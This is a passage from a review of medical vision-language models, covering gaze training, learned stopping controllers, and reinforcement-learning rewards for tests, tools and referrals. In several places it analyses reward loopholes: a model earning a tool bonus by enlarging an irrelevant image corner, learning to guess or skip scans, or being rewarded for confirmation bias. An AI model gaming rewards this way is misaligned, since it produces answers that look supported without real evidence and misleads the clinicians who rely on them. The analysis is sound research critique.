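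GazeX's predicted gaze positions correlated with the radiologists' actual positions at about 0.63, compared with 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically for a baseline model that had learned only the locations. Its reports also became more accurate, and leaving out any of the three training tasks made them worse. On X-rays that several radiologists had read, GazeX missed fewer findings than the baseline did, counting only findings that most of the radiologists reported.

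The training data are a reason to doubt that GazeX searches the X-ray more fully. Its gaze clusters come only from the moments before a radiologist reported something. They show where to look for a pleural effusion once one is suspected, but contain little information about how radiologists check areas that turn out to be normal. A search that continues after the first finding consists largely of such checks. GazeX also receives the whole image at once, so it can describe a path across the X-ray without having searched along it.

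Better recognition would explain the gains just as well, since the model learned which part of the chest goes with which finding. Comparing the model with one trained without a given task can't show that the viewing order itself mattered, because leaving out a task also removes training examples. Lee, Jing and colleagues acknowledge they have not yet measured the effect on miss rates or false positives in studies with radiologists. A direct test would use the nodule X-rays proposed earlier, with and without an added opacity. If gaze training helped the model find the nodule mainly when the opacity was present, that would be evidence of a fuller search.

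### Learning when to stop

*ActiveMedAgent* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the diagnosing VLM fixed and trains a separate program to decide when the VLM should stop. The study used the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The VLM starts with the information available when the patient arrives and can buy further sources, some text and some images, at set prices. After each purchase, it gives its current belief as a ranked list of candidate diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 1.

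During training, when the correct diagnosis is known, each purchase receives a score:

Utility of a step = (1 ÷ new rank of the correct diagnosis) − (1 ÷ old rank) − λ × (price ÷ price of the most expensive source)

The constant λ, which was 0.5 in the main experiments, sets the weight given to cost. If a $100 source moves the correct diagnosis from third place to first, and the most expensive source costs $300, the utility is 1 − 0.33 − 0.17 = 0.50. If the $300 source then moves the diagnosis down to fourth, the utility of that step is 0.25 − 1 − 0.50 = −1.25.

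A small neural network, the controller, is trained on a record of such steps. Its inputs include which sources the model already has, the probability of the leading diagnosis, its lead over the next one and the money spent so far. It learns to imitate past choices, each weighted by e raised to the power of its utility. The helpful $100 purchase would get a weight of 1.65 and the harmful $300 purchase 0.29. Once trained, the controller chooses whether to buy another source or commit to the current diagnosis. The system also stops if no remaining source seems worth its price.

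For that last check, the main experiments showed the VLM a source's actual result before deciding whether to buy it, and measured how much more certain the VLM became. This is a weakness, because a physician can't see a scan before deciding whether to order it. In one test, removing the preview lowered the score only slightly, from 62.5% to 60.5%.

The check also counts only increases in certainty, which could encourage premature closure. In the opacity example, a normal white cell count lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.60 to 0.41 and brings the probabilities of the three diagnoses closer together. The formula gives that result no value, although it shows that the leading diagnosis deserved less confidence.

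### When more evidence makes the answer worse

Ma and colleagues use the case of an eye patient to illustrate the benefit of stopping. GPT-4o mini bought clinical measurements for $20 and "biomarker hints" for $100. The hints moved the correct answer to first place, and the controller stopped. Buying all four sources, including retinal scans, cost $570, and the correct answer ranked fourth. But the correct answer was itself a combination of retinal signs, including atrophy, so the hints may have nearly stated it.

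The wider results compare the controller with two simpler policies: letting the VLM decide when to stop, and giving it everything.

| Cases | Model | VLM decides when to stop | All evidence | Trained controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) image quiz | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| NEJM image quiz | GPT-4o mini | 18.6% | 30.9% | 31.2% |
| Skin | GPT-4o | 45.5% | 47.1% | 47.5% |
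| Skin | GPT-4o mini | 20.4% | 36.1% | 37.3% |
| Eye | GPT-4o | 52.9% | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| Eye | GPT-4o mini | 23.5% | 47.1% | 52.9% |

The paper highlights GPT-4o mini's rise from 18.6% to 31.2% on the NEJM cases. On its own, the model always stopped after two of the three sources and did no better than with none (18.9%). Simply giving it all three raised its score to 30.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from no longer stopping too soon. The controller's contribution was to lower the cost per case from $1,125 to $706.

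This is good evidence that early stopping hurt these models, but in DDx-TRACE, supplying every brain scan barely helped. The results may differ because the NEJM quiz is built around a single image, so a model that skips one source may miss the decisive one.

Ma and colleagues also found 175 cases, across all six settings, in which the VLM was right with selected evidence but wrong with all of it, which they call information overload. This number means little without the number of cases the VLM got right only with all the evidence, which the paper doesn't give for these settings. On the NEJM and skin cases, using the controller produced only about 11 more correct answers than using all the evidence, out of more than 1,200. Either overload was rare there, or leaving evidence out did harm nearly as often as it helped.

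The eye cases show the largest overload effect, but the test may have used far fewer of them than the paper implies. The paper describes 1,268 cases, with 40% of them, or about 507, used for testing. With that many, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 52.9% should be about 9 points wide, but the reported interval is 27 points wide. Thirteen of the 14 accuracies reported for the eye cases are also multiples of 1/17, as they would be if the test had used 17 patients.

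Better evidence of overload comes from adding irrelevant sources to NEJM cases. With two of them, GPT-4o's accuracy on the full evidence fell from 57% to 49%, while the controller kept it at 62%. An ideal observer would have ignored the additions. (This test does include a reverse count, with 42 cases won by the controller and 18 by full evidence. But the same table lists exactly 140 ties for all ten methods it compares with the controller, which is an unlikely coincidence.)

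In five of the six settings, these VLMs did better when they took all the available evidence than when they decided for themselves when to stop, so always gathering more would usually have helped. This approach fails when a model handles extra material badly, and the remedy is to keep distracting material out of the prompt while still getting any scan the patient needs. The trained controller also closed prematurely in some cases, with 14 of the 48 failures that the researchers classified by hand coming from committing too early.

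### How rewarding only the answer can teach guessing

Researchers can also train the VLM itself to gather evidence, usually by reinforcement learning. The model tries a task repeatedly, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. *KEPO* (2026), a method for medical image questions, uses a typical simple reward that gives credit for the right format and final answer but not for the steps in between.

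Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the opacity case, and the patient does have pneumonia. In six attempts, the model immediately answers "pneumonia". In one, it requests the angiogram, sees that it is negative, and then answers "pneumonia". In another, it abstains. If we ignore the format, the seven correct answers each score 1 and the abstention scores 0, so the average is 0.875. A common training method reinforces each attempt according to how far its score is above or below the average. It therefore reinforces each of the six guesses as much as the attempt in which the model checked the angiogram, and makes abstaining less likely.

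If the patient has an infarct, only the attempt with the scan is right, and training strongly favours it. Over many patients, guessing pneumonia is right 60% of the time. Scanning first, then answering "infarct" after a positive result and "pneumonia" after a negative one, is right about 80% of the time (0.25 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.95). A reward for the final answer alone can therefore teach a model to request the scan.

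But this works only if the model can read the scan. The weak reader described earlier, which misreads 40% of angiograms, would be right only 51% of the time if it relied on its reading (0.25 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.60), which is worse than guessing. The same reward would teach this model to skip the scan. Since many VLMs read images poorly, training them on final answers alone could teach them to ignore the image, which is the habit researchers want to remove.

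Reinforcement learning also requires the model to request the scan in at least some attempts, so that there is a request to reward. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning mainly makes a VLM more likely to give correct answers it could already produce in some of its attempts. Training on worked examples did more to widen the range of answers it could produce. A model that never requests an angiogram will probably need training on examples of requesting one before reinforcement learning can help.

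### Rewarding the use of tools

*MEDVISTAGYM* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of training. It gives a VLM 15 tools, including ones that enlarge part of an image, outline an organ or search the medical literature. Giving the tools to InternVL3-8B, an open model, without training it to use them lowered its average accuracy on six sets of image questions from 54.7% to 38.9%. Models without this training often chose the wrong tool, used it at the wrong time or gave it malformed instructions.

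The researchers first trained the model on successful tool sequences written by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning. The reward included a bonus for using a tool, but only if the final answer was right. Accuracy rose to 63.1%, and this bonus worked better than rewarding tool use regardless of the answer.

About three quarters of the improvement over the original model came from one question set, SLAKE, where accuracy rose from 43.1% to 81.4%. The training data included SLAKE questions. Average accuracy on the other five sets rose only from 57.0% to 59.4%, so the training may not have taught the model to look more closely in general.

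The conditional bonus also has a loophole, because a model can earn it by enlarging an irrelevant corner of the image and then guessing correctly. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a finer-grained reward that credits each look at the image for supporting the answer and for improving later decisions, which should reduce the reward for pointless looks.

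### Rewarding questions, tests and referrals

Models can also be trained to gather new information about a patient, which enlarging an image doesn't provide. In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM with 8 billion parameters to interview patients, examine them and order tests, using published cases of rare diseases. Its rewards depended partly on how much of the relevant evidence it collected. The model diagnosed 37.1% of 2,500 cases correctly, 12.4 percentage points more than after training on examples alone. In 32.5% of cases, it both diagnosed correctly and collected at least half of the supporting test evidence, so about one in eight of its correct diagnoses lacked that much support.

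Two text-only projects reward the choice of tests more directly, and both show how difficult this is. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one reward for ranking the correct disease highly and another for proposing examinations consistent with the model's own list of diseases. The formula for the second reward doesn't include the correct diagnosis, so a model that lists only pneumonia and orders tests for pneumonia might score well. In that case, training would reward confirmation bias.

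*MedAction* (2026) rewards a test only if the model's leading diagnosis does not move further from the correct one afterwards. With this reward, 4.6% of tests were followed by a move in the wrong direction, compared with 15.2% when the model was rewarded for ordering the same tests as the medical record. Applied to a VLM, however, the reward could penalise a necessary scan that the model misread, and the model might then learn to avoid the scan rather than to read it correctly.

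Abstention needs its own reward too, and the later training stages of MedScope-4B provided one. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. Referring the case earned 0.5 if there was no lesion and lost 0.3 if there was one. If p is the probability of a lesion, and ignoring a bonus for marking its position, the expected scores are:

Answer "present": p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

Answer "absent": (1 − p) − 2p = 1 − 3p

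Refer: 0.5(1 − p) − 0.3p = 0.5 − 0.8p

Referring is the best choice when p is between about 0.23 and 0.66. For findings the researchers marked as critical, the model lost 4 points for missing a lesion, which lowers the bottom of this range to 0.12. The reward thus recreates the two thresholds a physician uses to decide when to test, and favors more caution for more dangerous diseases. Gurram and colleagues chose the point values without consulting clinicians. The reward doesn't explain much of MedScope-4B's results, since versions trained only on examples already had an average gap of 0.741.

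### Training on diseases that look alike

The immunising experiment suggests that training could also teach models the features that separate similar diseases. None of these training studies taught a VLM to tell such diseases apart and then tested whether it resisted a misleading case. The erased images come fairly close, but they contrast a lesion with its absence rather than one disease with another.

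In *Proactive Reasoning-with-Retrieval Framework for Medical Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a VLM to look up facts that distinguish one diagnosis from another. Part of the reward is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability the model gives the correct answer after the search divided by the probability it gives without the search. Raising that probability from 0.25 to 0.50 therefore earns 0.69 before weighting. In one example, the model looked up what could cause the abnormality it saw and ruled out diseases whose typical size and location did not match. The reward covers searches for medical knowledge, but not requests for more information about the patient.

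A direct test could copy the design used with the residents. Researchers would train one copy of a VLM on X-rays of pneumonia and infarct, with the distinguishing signs explained, and another on the same number of images of an unrelated pair of look-alike diseases. Both copies would then diagnose new cases from both pairs, with and without a misleading note, and could request further scans. If each copy improved only on the diseases it was trained on, the improvement would probably come from knowledge of those diseases. The images should come from real patients, since training on edited images did not help MedScope-4B with unedited colonoscopies.
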